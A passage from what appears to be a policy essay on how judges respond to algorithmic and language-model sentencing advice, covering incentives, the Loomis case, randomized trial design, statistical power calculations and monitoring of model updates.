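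An experiment on bail decisions gives some support for this trade-off. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi) found that paying people for accuracy did not make them follow an algorithm's advice more, but paying them to follow it did. A penalty for departing from advice creates the same incentive as a reward for following it. The experiment used money, so it can't show how strongly judges would react to paperwork or criticism.

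A court can ask judges for reasons without favoring the advice if they must give reasons whether or not they follow it. The rule in *Loomis* is similar. A judge who considers the scores must explain the other grounds for the sentence, whether or not the sentence agrees with the scores. This gives judges more to write in every case. Courts can also make clear that they expect departures. In *Loomis*, the court quoted the corrections department's estimate that staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and it expected judges to use their discretion too. Such a figure should not become a quota, because the right number of departures depends on how often the tool is wrong.

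The pressure on judges also depends on who sees when they depart from a recommendation. Chinese deviation alerts can reach a judge's superiors, who may influence the judge's career. Publishing each judge's departures would expose judges to blame whenever a released defendant committed a crime. If only the judge sees the records, the judge feels little pressure, but nobody else can spot a faulty benchmark or a judge who overrides advice only for certain groups. A reasonable compromise is to send the records to a research office that has no role in appointments or discipline. It could publish court-wide figures and give judges private reports, while appeal courts continued to review individual sentences for legal errors.

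### What a trial should measure

To find out whether a tool narrows the differences between judges, researchers should randomly choose which judges receive it. Randomizing only cases, as in Dane County, lets judges apply what they learn from the advice to cases without it. Courts should also assign cases to judges at random so that the judges' averages are comparable.

Researchers should report the spread of the judges' averages in each group as the main result, along with the overall average. They should also look for pattern noise by comparing outcomes for each type of case or by giving both groups the same written cases.

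Researchers should also check decisions that the advice doesn't cover. In Dane County, judges could order monitoring, drug testing or stay-away orders as well as cash bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues did not analyze these conditions. If a tool makes cash bail more uniform, strict judges might respond by ordering more of these other conditions.

A trial has to include wrong advice, because judges who copy every recommendation would look perfectly consistent. It would be unethical to mislead judges about real defendants, but researchers can plant errors in written cases. They might add another man's burglary to the record the tool uses, or omit a fact that should reduce the sentence, while keeping the judge's case file correct. Each judge should also see similar cases with sound advice. The Wisconsin warning experiment shows why both are necessary. Its graphical warnings made people follow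 the advice less, which would have looked like healthy skepticism if the researchers hadn't known when the advice was right.

### How many judges a trial needs

An F-test compares the spread in two groups by dividing one group's variance by the other's. If the tool has no effect, the ratio should be close to 1, but it will vary by chance, especially when there are few judges. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a ratio at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The table assumes the judges' averages follow a bell curve and the researchers have measured them precisely.

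| Judges in each group | How many times larger one variance must be | Equivalent reduction in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 25 | 2.3 | 34% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 18% |

If every judge gives the advice a weight of 0.3, which cuts the variance by about half, a trial the size of Philadelphia's would detect the improvement only about 13% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial would need about 65 judges in each group.

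In practice it would need more judges, because a judge's average also depends on which cases they happen to get. Suppose judges jail about half of all defendants, their true jailing rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and advice reduces this to 7. The true variances are 100 and 49. With 100 cases per judge, chance adds about 25 to each, so the observed variances are about 125 and 74, and their ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The researchers would then need about 115 judges in each group. With 400 cases per judge, about 75 would be enough.

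The F-test is also sensitive to outliers, so a single extremely harsh judge can change the result. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by using each judge's earlier record to compare how strongly past severity predicts present severity among judges with and without advice. Suppose two judges' average sentences have long been 10 months apart. Without advice, the gap should stay at about 10 months, but if both judges give the advice a weight of 0.3, it should shrink to 7. Extreme judges tend to drift toward the average anyway, but that happens in both groups.

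Testing whether a national benchmark brings courts closer together is even harder, because researchers would have to randomize whole courts. Even if all 94 American federal districts took part, with 47 in each group, the variance between courts in one group would have to be about 1.8 times that in the other for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Following the tool over time

A trial that lasts a few months may not show a recommendation's lasting influence, because the tool is new and the judges' training is fresh. In Virginia, the influence of the risk recommendation faded within a few years. A recommendation's influence could also grow over time if new judges learn to sentence with the benchmark on the screen and never form a view without it. A court can check for either change by introducing the tool in stages and keeping some randomly chosen judges without it for several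 years.

The tool will also change. The *Loomis* court wanted its warning updated as new research appeared, and recognized that risk tools need regular adjustment as populations change. A language model may need checking more often, because its supplier can replace it with a new version that recommends different sentences for the same cases. Before each update, a court using the model could run the old and new versions on the same closed cases and compare the average and spread of their recommendations. If the average recommendation rises from 24 months to 27, judges who give it a weight of 0.3 will add almost a month to the average sentence, although the law has not changed.
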